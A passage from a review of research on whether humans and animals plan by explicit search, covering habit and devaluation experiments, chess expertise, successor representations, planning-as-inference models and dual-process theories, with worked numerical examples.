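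Daw notes that the theory's predictions are so precise that experimenters have repeatedly shown them to be false. He thinks the problem is mainly that the theory covers only part of behaviour, rather than that it is wrong. It deals mostly with what dopamine does in two parts of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, and dopamine probably has different functions elsewhere. It also can't explain how a rat takes a new route when the experimenter blocks the old one. The recordings are good evidence that the brain computes something like a prediction error, but they don't show how many of an animal's choices depend on it.

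### The test for habit

Watching a rat press a lever for food doesn't reveal whether it presses because it expects food or because it has come to press whenever it sees the lever. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard way to find out, which Adams and Dickinson developed. It has three stages:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
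2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. This is outcome devaluation.
3. The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts how often it presses. No food arrives during this stage, since the rat could otherwise learn from fresh experience that pressing no longer pays.

When a rat no longer wants a food, it will press a lever less only if it knows that pressing produces that food and takes its loss of interest into account. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they keep pressing, and researchers conclude that the behaviour has become a habit.

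Devaluation applies one of the four tests for search, whether behaviour changes when the goal changes. A rat that stops pressing has used knowledge of an outcome, but it may have considered only one action and one result. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for search, although failing it can be good evidence against search.

Rats also seem to deliberate less when they repeat a choice. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, recorded seven rats in a maze with two junctions, where rats sometimes stop and look back and forth along the paths. As the rats repeated the same pair of choices, they did this less at the first junction, and their paths became more uniform. The pausing did not decline at the second junction, and it increased there when the first turn had led somewhere unexpected.

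### Failures to produce habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that extensive training produces habits in people too. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, each signalled by a different abstract image. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

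De Wit and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect of training in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. In two, people learned to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, and the experimenters then removed the threat. A third used a different reward task, and the last two followed Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible. In the final experiment, with 51 people, the three-day group pressed about 11,400 times during training and the one-day group about 2,100 times. Both groups then cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar degree. The data were 3.7 times as probable if the amount of training made no difference to this reduction as if it did.

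The same people also took a faster test, in which each image appeared for 0.8 seconds and they had to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the wanted one and fewer than three times for the other. The longer training did change how the task felt, since the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to.

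These results do not rule out habits. People in all five experiments still responded somewhat for outcomes they no longer wanted, and de Wit and colleagues accept that more training might have had an effect. De Wit and colleagues also reminded people on each training day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks. Tricomi's volunteers heard this only on the first day, so the one-day group heard it on the day of the test and the three-day group heard it two days before.

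*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses two later replications, one of them at several sites, that also found no effect of training. The researchers who ran them noticed that most people in both groups had barely changed their behaviour after eating the snack. They concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so further training adds little. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it straight away and may have planned to keep it for later.

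To rule out this possibility, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used pictures of diamonds and gold bars that stood for money. After one or three days of training, they announced that one of the two items would now reduce the person's earnings. Among 107 people, longer training again made no significant difference to how far they cut back. A cluster analysis classed 71 of them as clearly adjusting to the news, made up of 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three. If longer training produced habits, a smaller proportion of the three-day group should have adjusted. People who changed their behaviour less also tended to rate the two items as more alike, which suggests that some had misunderstood the announcement. The researchers found a similar but weak relation when they reanalysed the two replications with snacks, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28.

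The second standard test for habit, in which responding now prevents the reward, also failed to detect habit induction in people (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a doubt about earlier positive findings, because people in that type of experiment knew about the outcomes, and this knowledge could have guided their seemingly habitual responses.

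These failures remove what looked like the most direct human evidence that repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits. They don't show that people search, however. Somebody who has just heard that gold costs money can avoid pressing for it without searching, simply by remembering not to. Three days of practice at a keyboard is also a poor substitute for the years of repetition behind an everyday habit, such as using the same door.

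### Habits that appear under time pressure

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, proposed that people do form habits in the laboratory but usually replace the habitual response before they act on it. They tested this by having 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed about 44 trials to master the new arrangement. The same people needed about 40 trials after minimal practice on another set of symbols, so by this measure the four days had not produced a habit.

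The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Each person heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment, between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people could only guess. Between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during practice. With more time, they increasingly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, people showed no such rise in old responses.

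Hardwick and colleagues explain this by proposing that the brain prepares the old response soon after the symbol appears, and a slower process then replaces it with the correct one. People make whichever response is ready when they have to act. A model of this kind fitted 17 of the 22 people better than a model without habits. Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials, and pressed the old key even more often when they had little time. The researchers could explain most of this increase by assuming that these people prepared the old response sooner, which left more time to make it by mistake. They did not need to assume that the habit had become stronger.

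Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, repeated this test and also combined time pressure with outcome devaluation. All participants had the same six days of training, earning points for the right response to each of four pictures. For 28 people, the researchers then swapped the correct responses to two of the pictures. Consistent with Hardwick's result, they gave the old responses far more often when they had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare than when they had longer, and the rate fell by about 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times.

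The other 29 people learned that one type of outcome had lost its value and that they should stop responding for it. Even with the least time, they held back on about 83% of the relevant trials. With more time they made, if anything, slightly more mistakes, although much of the increase came from two people who seemed to be doing the opposite of what the instructions asked. People were also less willing to press anything when hurried, and after Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, mistakes did fall with more time, but only a little. Time pressure therefore reliably reveals an old response when people have to choose a different one, but has much less effect when they have to do nothing. The experiment had no group with minimal training, so it can't show how much of either effect came from practice.

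These experiments are the best laboratory evidence that practice gives people automatic responses. They provide less evidence about what replaces those responses. A person who remembers that a symbol now goes with a different key has retrieved a new rule, which takes longer than acting on an old habit but doesn't require them to predict or compare outcomes. "Goal-directed" behaviour in this research often means only that people can follow changed instructions.

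### Whether habits depend on reward

In the dopamine theory, actions become established because they led to reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in *Habits without Values* (2019) that repetition alone is enough. Their rule for the strength of a habit, H, can be written like this:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (c − H(s, a))

Here c is 1 for the action the person just took in situation s and 0 for every other action, and α is again a learning rate. The formula does not include reward, so if a habit has a strength of 0.5 and α is 0.2, one more repetition raises the strength to 0.6 whether or not the action was rewarded.

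When the reward moves from the market to the harbour, the model-free traveller's stored value for the market falls with each disappointing trip. Under the repetition rule, each trip to the market instead strengthens the habit of going there. Another process must have chosen the market in the first place and must intervene to end the habit. In Miller and colleagues' model, that process is a goal-directed system that predicts outcomes. Their account therefore attributes much of behaviour to habits, but these habits form by repeating choices first made through prediction.

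Miller and colleagues showed that in their model, as in experiments, overtrained animals keep responding after the reward is devalued. The model also explains why people and animals tend to repeat recent choices whether or not they were rewarded. Hardwick's experiment can't be used to distinguish between the two accounts, because the response people practised was also the correct one. Morris and Cushman treat model-free control as the source of habits, but accept that if this is wrong, their evidence for model-free control in people concerns some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

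Morris and Cushman also describe the possibility that a habit is a sequence of actions stored as a single unit. For example, a person decides to tie their shoes, then runs through the movements without evaluating each one. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine had proposed that such sequences could explain all the apparent evidence for model-free control in people. Morris and Cushman designed two experiments in which stored sequences and model-free control predicted different choices, and found signs of both. Stored sequences would reduce the computation needed for search without replacing it, since someone choosing between "drive to work" and "take the train" doesn't have to consider every turn.

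### Chess

Chess is a harder case for the view that people rarely search, and psychologists have argued about it since the 1940s. Habits depend on familiar situations, but most chess games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before. If strong players choose moves without much search, they must recognise features that the new position shares with positions they have seen before.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed people chess positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, he proposed in 1946 that strong players build a decision tree by going over it repeatedly and looking further each time. But the stronger players did not describe their thinking differently from the weaker ones. The players were plainly searching, but search did not seem to explain why some of them were better.

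Stronger players did do better in a second experiment, placing more pieces correctly when de Groot asked them to memorise a position and set it up again. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions, many of them impossible in a real game. A master did far better than weaker players with real positions but lost nearly all of this advantage with scrambled ones, so the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon suggested that players store many small patterns, which they called chunks, and can remember a position as a few chunks instead of two dozen separate pieces.

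This is strong evidence that experts see the board differently, but remembering a position is different from choosing a move. A familiar chunk might bring a good move to mind and make search less necessary. It might also make imagined positions easier to track and let the player search further. Practice could improve both memory and search without either causing the other.

Experiments that interfere with search test its importance more directly. If experts rely mainly on recognition, which is fast, time pressure should hurt them less than it hurts novices, who have few patterns to recognize. Dennis Holding made players choose moves under time pressure in one study and while counting backwards in another. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that both conditions affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts benefit more from search. This interpretation assumes that neither condition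 interfered with recognition. Experts may also have been affected more because they had more skill to lose.

Fernand Gobet and Simon argued instead that recognition accounts for most of a grandmaster's skill. Their evidence was that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played only about 100 rating points below his usual strength when he faced several strong opponents at once, with much less time for each move than they had. But a player with less time can still search a little, and 100 points is a substantial loss at that level.

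Studies that directly compare how far chess players search also disagree. Gobet and Simon found no difference between experts and novices in 1998, but Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet reported in 2004 that skilled players search more and look deeper. One proposal that could reconcile these results is that players advance from novice to expert by searching better, while further progress to grandmaster depends on recognising patterns. Comparisons among players who are already strong would then find little difference in search. In four-in-a-row, van Opheusden and colleagues found that people improved at both planning further ahead and noticing patterns.

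Evan Russek and colleagues studied how long chess players spend on their moves, using 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. To estimate how valuable further thought was in each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to compare the move that looks best after a shallow search with the move that looks best after a deep one. Further thought is more valuable when the deep search finds a much better move. Players tended to spend longer on such positions, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly.

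Players who chose every move by recognition would have little reason to slow down in those particular positions, so the result suggests that people think ahead when it helps. However, the study measured what a search by Stockfish would gain, not what players do with the extra time. Recognition also has a role that search can't easily take over, because a player has to sense that a position deserves thought before working out what the thought would achieve. Stronger players seem better at this. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that no model yet describes step by step how people plan in chess.

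### Recognising one option and checking it

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how experts make urgent decisions by interviewing experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The researchers expected to hear how the commanders had weighed their options, but the commanders said they had seldom compared any. Usually they had recognised the kind of situation they were in, and that had brought a course of action to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. When the situation was unusual, a commander would imagine carrying out the action, go ahead if it seemed likely to work, and otherwise adjust it or turn to the next idea.

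In one of Klein's cases, a rescue team had to lift a semiconscious woman who had fallen or jumped from a highway overpass and landed on the metal supports of a road sign. The leader considered three methods one at a time, without ranking them against each other. He first thought of a rescue harness, but when he imagined fastening it, he realized that moving her into position could injure her. He rejected another strap for much the same reason. Then he thought of a belt that firefighters wear on ladders, imagined the team sliding it under her and lifting her, and gave the order.

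Klein presented this as an alternative to the idea that decision makers compare options, but it still includes explicit search, although a very short one. The leader met the four tests because he represented several candidates, predicted the outcome of each, judged whether it was good enough, and acted on the judgement. He considered them one at a time and stopped at the first that was good enough, a strategy that Simon had named satisficing. A commander who accepts the first idea after imagining it carried out has made a prediction and judged it, but doesn't meet the first test because there was only one candidate. A commander who acts on recognition alone doesn't search at all.

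The commanders described their thinking after the event, and people may not notice or remember a comparison that took a second. Klein and his colleagues obtained more direct evidence in 1995, when they asked chess players to say each move as it came to mind. The first moves that players mentioned were much better than randomly chosen legal moves. Players had therefore done most of the selection before they could describe any deliberation. Imagining the outcome can still prevent a bad choice, but it adds little when the first idea is already good.

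## The view that the brain plans without examining options one by one

Stored values and habits allow faster choices than search, but they adapt more slowly when circumstances change. A third group of theories holds that the brain can avoid much of this trade-off. A person could respond sensibly to a new goal without imagining courses of action one by one, because the brain either has stored useful predictions in advance or works on all parts of a plan at once. Daw's network, which settles on the values of all actions together, is one example. Other proposals need less computation when a person chooses, or are closer to what neuroscientists have recorded in the brain.

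### Storing where each state leads

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a stored table of how often an agent expects to visit each state in future from each starting state. It separates two things that a model-free value combines: where the agent is likely to go, and how rewarding those places are. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let T be a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step when the agent behaves as usual, and let R list the reward in each state. The value of every state is the reward there, plus the expected reward one step later, two steps later and so on:

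V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. (In the pruning model, the same letter stood for the probability of stopping.) I is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's presence in its current state, and T² contains the probabilities of reaching each state in two steps. M, the sum in brackets, is the successor representation. Multiplying that sum by (I − γT) cancels every term except I, so

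M = (I − γT)⁻¹

Consider again the traveller who has learned to go to the market and turn left, and who would turn right at the harbour. The trip has only two steps, so γ can be 1. These are the rows of M for the places where the traveller has a choice:

| Starting from | Home | Market | Harbour | Market, left | Market, right | Harbour, left | Harbour, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
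| Market | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rewards for the last four columns are 5, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying each entry by its column's reward and adding the products across each row gives a value of 5 for home, 5 for the market and 1 for the harbour.

When the reward of 5 moves to the left turn at the harbour, the traveller only has to change R. The market's value falls to 0 and the harbour's stays at 1, so the traveller goes to the harbour on the next trip. There, the left turn is worth 5 and the right turn 1, so the traveller turns left. The model-free traveller made five unrewarded trips to the market before switching to the harbour, where it turned the wrong way.

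A blocked route causes more trouble. Suppose the rewards are back in their original places, and the traveller hears that the left turn at the market has closed. A model-based traveller would work out that the market is now worth 0 and go to the harbour. But M still has a 1 for reaching the left turn from the market, so the market keeps its value of 5 and the traveller goes there for nothing. M changes only with experience. After a move from s to s′, the usual learning rule corrects the whole row for s:

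M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α × ( I(s, ·) + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) )

This works like Q-learning, except that it learns to predict visits instead of reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, three wasted trips reduce the entry for the closed turn from 1 to 0.125. The market's value is then 0.63, so the traveller tries the harbour on the fourth trip. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed this rule without testing it against alternatives, such as rules that update several earlier states after each move.

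M's predictions also hold only if the traveller's later choices stay the same. If a reward of 8 appears at the harbour's left turn while the market still offers 5, the harbour's row continues to predict a right turn, so the harbour's value stays at 1 and the traveller goes to the market.

The successor representation passes all four tests for search at the first step, since the traveller compares two places by predicting where each leads and scoring the result. After that step it fails the first test, because its predictions include no alternatives to the usual choices. It therefore sometimes fails the fourth test as well, and the traveller misses a goal that requires a different choice later on.

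### What people get wrong after a change

Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) looked for these failures in people. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each, they watched two sequences of three pictures that led to different rewards, and rated which starting picture they preferred. They then watched the sequences again from the middle picture onwards. In eight games, the researchers had swapped the two rewards. In another eight, they had swapped the connections, so that each middle picture now led to the other ending. The other four games did not change. Finally, people rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

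Swapping either the rewards or the connections should reverse a person's preference. A model-based learner would adjust equally well to both swaps, a model-free learner would adjust to neither, and a learner with only a successor representation would adjust to the swapped rewards but not the swapped connections. People adjusted to both, but significantly more to the swapped rewards (p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer after the connections changed.

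A second experiment, in which 88 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, included a condition to check whether people simply find connections harder to learn than rewards. In this condition, a large new reward appeared in a room that people had learned to avoid, as with the reward of 8 at the harbour. Only the rewards changed, but the best route now required a different choice at the second step. The odds that people switched to the better first move after an ordinary change of rewards were about 1.9 times the odds in this condition and about 2.2 times the odds after a change of connections.

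This is good evidence that people reuse stored predictions about where their actions lead. However, many people adjusted in the two harder conditions, which stored predictions alone would not have allowed. A mixture of the successor representation and model-based control fitted the results, but the experiments do not show what the model-based part consists of. People may have simulated the new route when they had to choose, which would explain the slower answers, or replay may have updated their stored predictions beforehand.

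### Allowing for new choices later on

The successor representation avoids the hardest part of planning, which is that the best choice now depends on the best choices later. In the model-based equation, "max" stands for those later choices, and a planner has to work it out again at every state when the goal changes. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, replace it with a smoother calculation. Their agent has a default policy, such as choosing at random, and pays a cost for departing from it. If only the end points carry rewards, the value of any earlier state is

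v(s) = log Σ d(s′) × e^v(s′)

where d(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ under the default policy. High values dominate the sum, so the result is close to the best value available. Raising e to the power of each side removes the logarithm and leaves only multiplication and addition. The agent can therefore store one table, the default representation, and use it to convert any set of final rewards into values for every state in a single calculation.

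Suppose the market's left turn is still worth 5, the harbour's left turn is now worth 8, and the default is to take each turn half the time. The market is then worth log(½e⁵ + ½e⁰), or 4.3, and the harbour log(½e⁸ + ½e¹), or 7.3, so the traveller heads for the harbour about 95% of the time, despite having always turned right at the harbour before.

In Piray and Daw's simulations, the method found routes with nearly the lowest total penalty through seven-level decision trees with random penalties. It also found the shortest path between every pair of places in a 10 × 10 maze. When a barrier goes up, the agent can add a correction to the old table instead of rebuilding it. But the method can fail when actions have uncertain results. In one example, an option leads to a gain or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The method treats the gain as something the agent can bring about, so the agent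 chooses this option over one with a higher expected value.

Some evidence from rats is consistent with a stored map that does not depend on the animal's usual choices. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as a rat moves around, changed their firing pattern when walls turned an open space into a hairpin maze, but not when rats learned to run the same hairpin path without walls. A successor representation based on the rats' usual movements should have changed in both cases. However, these recordings do not show that rats use the map to choose a route.

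The default representation passes the fourth test in many cases where the successor representation fails. It still does not list alternative plans separately, because the calculation combines all later routes into one number for each next step.

### Assuming success and inferring the actions

*Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes a theory in which an agent plans much as a detective reasons backwards from a known result to the actions that probably produced it. The agent has an internal model of how actions lead to states and rewards. It assumes that it will be rewarded, then infers which actions would make that assumption most plausible.

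Suppose that in the original journey a reward of 5 counts as certain success, a reward of 1 as a 20% chance of success and a reward of 0 as failure. At first, the traveller treats every turn as equally likely. The chance of success is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 from the market and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 from the harbour. If the trip succeeds, the probability that the traveller went to the market is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Success also means that the traveller turned left at the market or right at the harbour. The traveller adopts these probabilities as a new policy and repeats the inference. The probability of going to the market rises to 96%, then 99%, and approaches 100%.

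This procedure moves information between neighbouring states instead of listing complete routes. Information about what is reachable moves forwards, and information about success moves backwards. In the six-box task that Huys and colleagues used, eight moves give 256 possible sequences but only 48 combinations of a box and a move number, so the procedure takes much less work than checking every sequence. It predicts outcomes and responds to new goals. It assigns a probability to each possible action at each junction but doesn't represent whole rival plans, so it passes the first test only for single actions.

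Planning as inference doesn't always avoid search. Botvinick and Toussaint note that an agent could use the same internal model to sample possible sequences of actions, which would be a form of tree search. The theory specifies what the planner should work out, and the brain could do this in several ways. They also acknowledge that most of the work at the time was theoretical and did not fully address the limits of human planning.

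Solway and Botvinick developed a version for the brain in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*. Under some conditions, its repeated rounds of inference are equivalent to evidence accumulation, a standard account of simple decisions in which noisy evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. They later tested this idea on choices with several steps. As Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the study, people ranked a set of items by how much they wanted them, then made a series of choices between the same items arranged in a decision tree. Their behaviour fit a model in which evidence for every path built up in parallel and the paths competed to reach a threshold.

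A race between paths passes all four tests for explicit search. The paths are the candidates, the items along them are the predicted outcomes, and the accumulated evidence is the score that determines the choice. If people plan this way, they use explicit search without examining options one by one. The method needs a separate tally for every path, so it is practical only for small trees.

### Settling into a whole plan

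Some models of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plan without scoring paths. In the model from *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011), activity spreads through a network of connected places until a route emerges. More recent models start from the finding that when a monkey or mouse has to carry out a sequence of actions, its brain represents all the steps at the same time, each in a separate group of neurons.

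Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose that such groups of neurons can also work out the sequence. In their model, the spacetime attractor, each neuron stands for being at a particular place after a particular number of moves. Two neurons excite each other if a person could be at one place and then, a move later, at the other. Neurons for different places at the same time inhibit each other. The network settles when the activity r of every neuron fits this pattern:

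r(i, t) ∝ e^(βR(i, t)) × (activity at t − 1 in places that lead to i) × (activity at t + 1 in places reachable from i)

Here i is a place, t is the number of moves from now, R(i, t) is the reward for being there at that time, and β sets how strongly reward counts. Because the terms multiply, a neuron stays active only if its place connects to active places one move earlier and one move later. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the network receives a reward signal for the restaurant at the first time and the cinema at the second, then fills in the movements between them. A successor representation can't do this because it records how often the agent will visit each place but not when.

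In a maze with two equally good routes, activity first spreads along both and then settles on one. The network therefore briefly represents alternatives, but as competing places at each step rather than as two complete plans. Its connections contain a model of what leads to what, and new rewards produce a new plan. It fails the third test because it never scores a route by adding up the rewards along it.

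Jensen and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network, on a task where the reward at each place changed from moment to moment. Training corrected only the next action, but the networks learned to represent the places they would visit several moves later. The connections between their representations of successive moves closely matched the map of the environment, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for maps of other environments. Networks trained on easier tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably develop such representations. Gradient descent can therefore produce this kind of planning, but in these experiments it did so reliably only when simpler methods were not enough. Bush and colleagues found a related mechanism in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where plans spread from square to square.

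In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar model by treating planning as inference. They simulated an experiment in which monkeys moved a cursor through a maze to a goal three moves away. In the simulation, neurons for several possible moves at each step first became more active. The neurons for unsuccessful moves then fell silent, leaving those for the three chosen moves active together. Recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex had also shown neurons for different moves active together before the first movement.

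These recordings show that the brain can hold a whole plan at once, but not how it found the plan. A monkey that had searched step by step could store the result in the same way, and in some of the other experiments the researchers had shown the monkey the sequence to carry out. Jensen and colleagues accept that existing data cannot test their theory. They suggest stimulating neurons that represent one place at a later step, which should draw the animal's plan and behaviour towards that place at that time. *Planning in the brain* (2022), a review of earlier work across several species and recording methods, instead found that the evidence fitted planning that is "focused, depth-limited, and serial", but that the data could not settle more detailed questions about the method.

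### Simplified problems and subgoals

People can also avoid search by making the problem smaller before they plan. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed that people choose a simplified picture of a problem by weighing how good a plan it allows against how much they have to keep in mind:

value of a picture = value of the plan it leads to − cost of the details it includes

If keeping an obstacle in mind takes as much effort as one extra step in a maze, then a wall that would add four steps to the route if overlooked is worth including in the plan, but a wall in a far corner that affects no sensible route is not. Ho and colleagues had people plan routes through on-screen mazes and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported greater awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include.

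Such reports show what people noticed, but not how they planned with it. A simplified maze may have one obvious route, which requires no search, or several for the planner to compare. The four tests therefore apply to whatever planning method a person uses on the simplified problem. The simplification also needs explaining, since somebody who already knows which walls matter seems to have done part of the planning. Experience with similar mazes could supply this knowledge, as it supplies a chess player's sense of which moves deserve attention.

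Subgoals reduce the work in a different way. In the six-box task, a person who knows which box to reach after four of the eight moves has only 16 sequences to consider in each half, or 32 in total. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people both pruned this task and divided it into smaller ones. Each half may still require explicit search unless the person already knows how to reach the subgoal.

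A planner can also find subgoals by working backwards. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* applies this idea to Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Every vehicle in the car's way has to move (the "and" part), but any way of moving it will do (the "or" part), and each of those ways may require other vehicles to move first. A model that reasons this way predicted people's moves better than one that moved at random until it was close enough to find a solution. The comparison was with a rather weak form of search, since a good forward planner would not move at random when far from the goal. Backward reasoning considers alternatives and predicts what they make possible, but it fails the third test if the player accepts the first workable move without scoring it. Wentworth would still call it search, as he does the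 grocery shopper's reasoning.

### Whether these methods are separate from simulation

One reply is that methods based on stored predictions differ from step-by-step simulation only in how much work they leave for the moment of choice. For example, Piray and Daw compared planners that examined seven-level trees to a fixed depth and used the average value of everything below it. The depth-one planner was equivalent to a successor representation learned from random choices, while the depth-seven planner examined the whole tree. By this measure, the successor representation is a very shallow search that uses an average for the rest of the tree. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* similarly shows that learning rules like those of model-free control can produce flexible choices if they work with stored predictions about future states.

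The reply is less convincing for the spacetime attractor, because this network settles into one plan and would not start scoring several if it looked further ahead. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the attractor and search work together. The attractor would plan quickly in familiar surroundings, where the brain has had time to learn the connections. Slower search would take over in new surroundings, perhaps starting from a partial plan that the attractor supplies.

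The number of possible states also limits how far these methods can replace simulation. In its basic form, a successor representation has an entry for every pair of states, and a spacetime attractor has a neuron for every place at every step. That is feasible for a small maze, but four-in-a-row has far too many positions. To use either method there, a player would need a much simpler description of the board, in which many positions count as the same state.

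## The view that people do both and switch between them

Many researchers think that people sometimes search and sometimes act without searching. This view comes from two lines of research. Psychologists who study reasoning distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, while researchers who model learning distinguish model-free from model-based control. The two distinctions overlap less than people often assume. Proponents of the mixed view need to explain how the brain decides when search is worth the effort, preferably without requiring another search to make that decision.

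### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways. Keith Stanovich labelled these System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich write about Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead, because fast thinking comes from many systems in the brain, including those for habits, emotions and well-practised skills. A Type 1 process starts automatically when the right stimulus appears and makes little demand on working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. A Type 2 process needs working memory and allows hypothetical thinking, in which people imagine a situation while keeping it separate from what they believe.

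One example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but only about 10% of people get it right. Most choose A alone or A and 3, which are the symbols in the rule. People make this mistake more often when they have to hurry or remember something else at the same time, which suggests that avoiding it takes working memory.

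According to Evans and Stanovich, a Type 1 process supplies the first answer, and Type 2 thinking may then check and replace it. Type 2 thinking is less likely to do so when the first answer feels right, even in tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy.

### Where the two distinctions differ

Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, say that recent research equates the fast system with model-free control and the slow system with model-based control. This is partly right, since search usually takes more time and memory than looking up a stored value. Evans and Stanovich also include mental simulation in their definition of Type 2 thinking and count well-learned associations as Type 1.

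But slow thinking does not have to be search. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of multiplying 220 by 30. A person multiplies 22 by 3 to get 66, then adds two zeros to get 6,600. This takes effort and working memory, but the person follows a fixed procedure and considers no alternatives. People also think slowly to justify an answer they already have. Those who choose A and 3 in the card puzzle, for example, defend their choice with arguments about the logic of the rule. Hypothetical thinking may involve imagining only one possibility, which fails the first test for search because that test requires several candidates.

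Fast thinking can also use a model. A successor representation or a spacetime attractor can give a quick answer based on knowledge of what leads to what, without comparing plans one by one. Response time is therefore a poor guide to whether someone searched.

### Objections to the two-system picture

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, want psychologists to abandon the division of thinking into two types. They say the division assumes that conscious thinking is also effortful, intentional and controllable, and that unconscious thinking is none of these. In their view, nobody has shown that these four features are correlated, and there are good reasons to think they are not.

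In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) reply that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the two types. Two of the co-authors, Evans and Stanovich, had already written in 2013 that most of the features usually listed are typical but not essential. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a theory with a single feature, unrelated to any other, predicts nothing. They also quote recent papers in which their critics still describe Type 1 thinking as fast and undemanding and Type 2 as slow and effortful.

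Melnikoff and Bargh have a point that psychologists use the two labels loosely. But predictions do follow from Evans and Stanovich's definition, for example that a second task that occupies working memory will interfere with Type 2 thinking. The dispute matters less for the question of search, because even if slow thinking were always conscious, effortful and deliberate, that would not show that people compare options when they think slowly.

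De Neys objects to a different assumption, that some answers are available only through slow thinking. Suppose a person wins a prize for drawing a red marble and can draw from a tray of 10 marbles with 1 red or a tray of 100 with 9 red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. In the usual dual-process account, those who choose correctly overcame this first impulse by thinking. Experimenters test this by asking people for an immediate answer, often while they are memorising something, and then letting them reconsider for as long as they like. De Neys reports that people who finish with the right answer usually gave it the first time. In a large study by Lawson and colleagues, preventing careful thought lowered accuracy on a range of such problems only from 62% to 52%.

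The assumption also makes it hard to explain how people know when to think. If only slow thinking can produce the right answer, a person cannot notice that a fast answer conflicts with it until they have already thought slowly. De Neys therefore proposes that fast thinking produces both answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and that people start to deliberate when the strengths are too similar. He measures their uncertainty as

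U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

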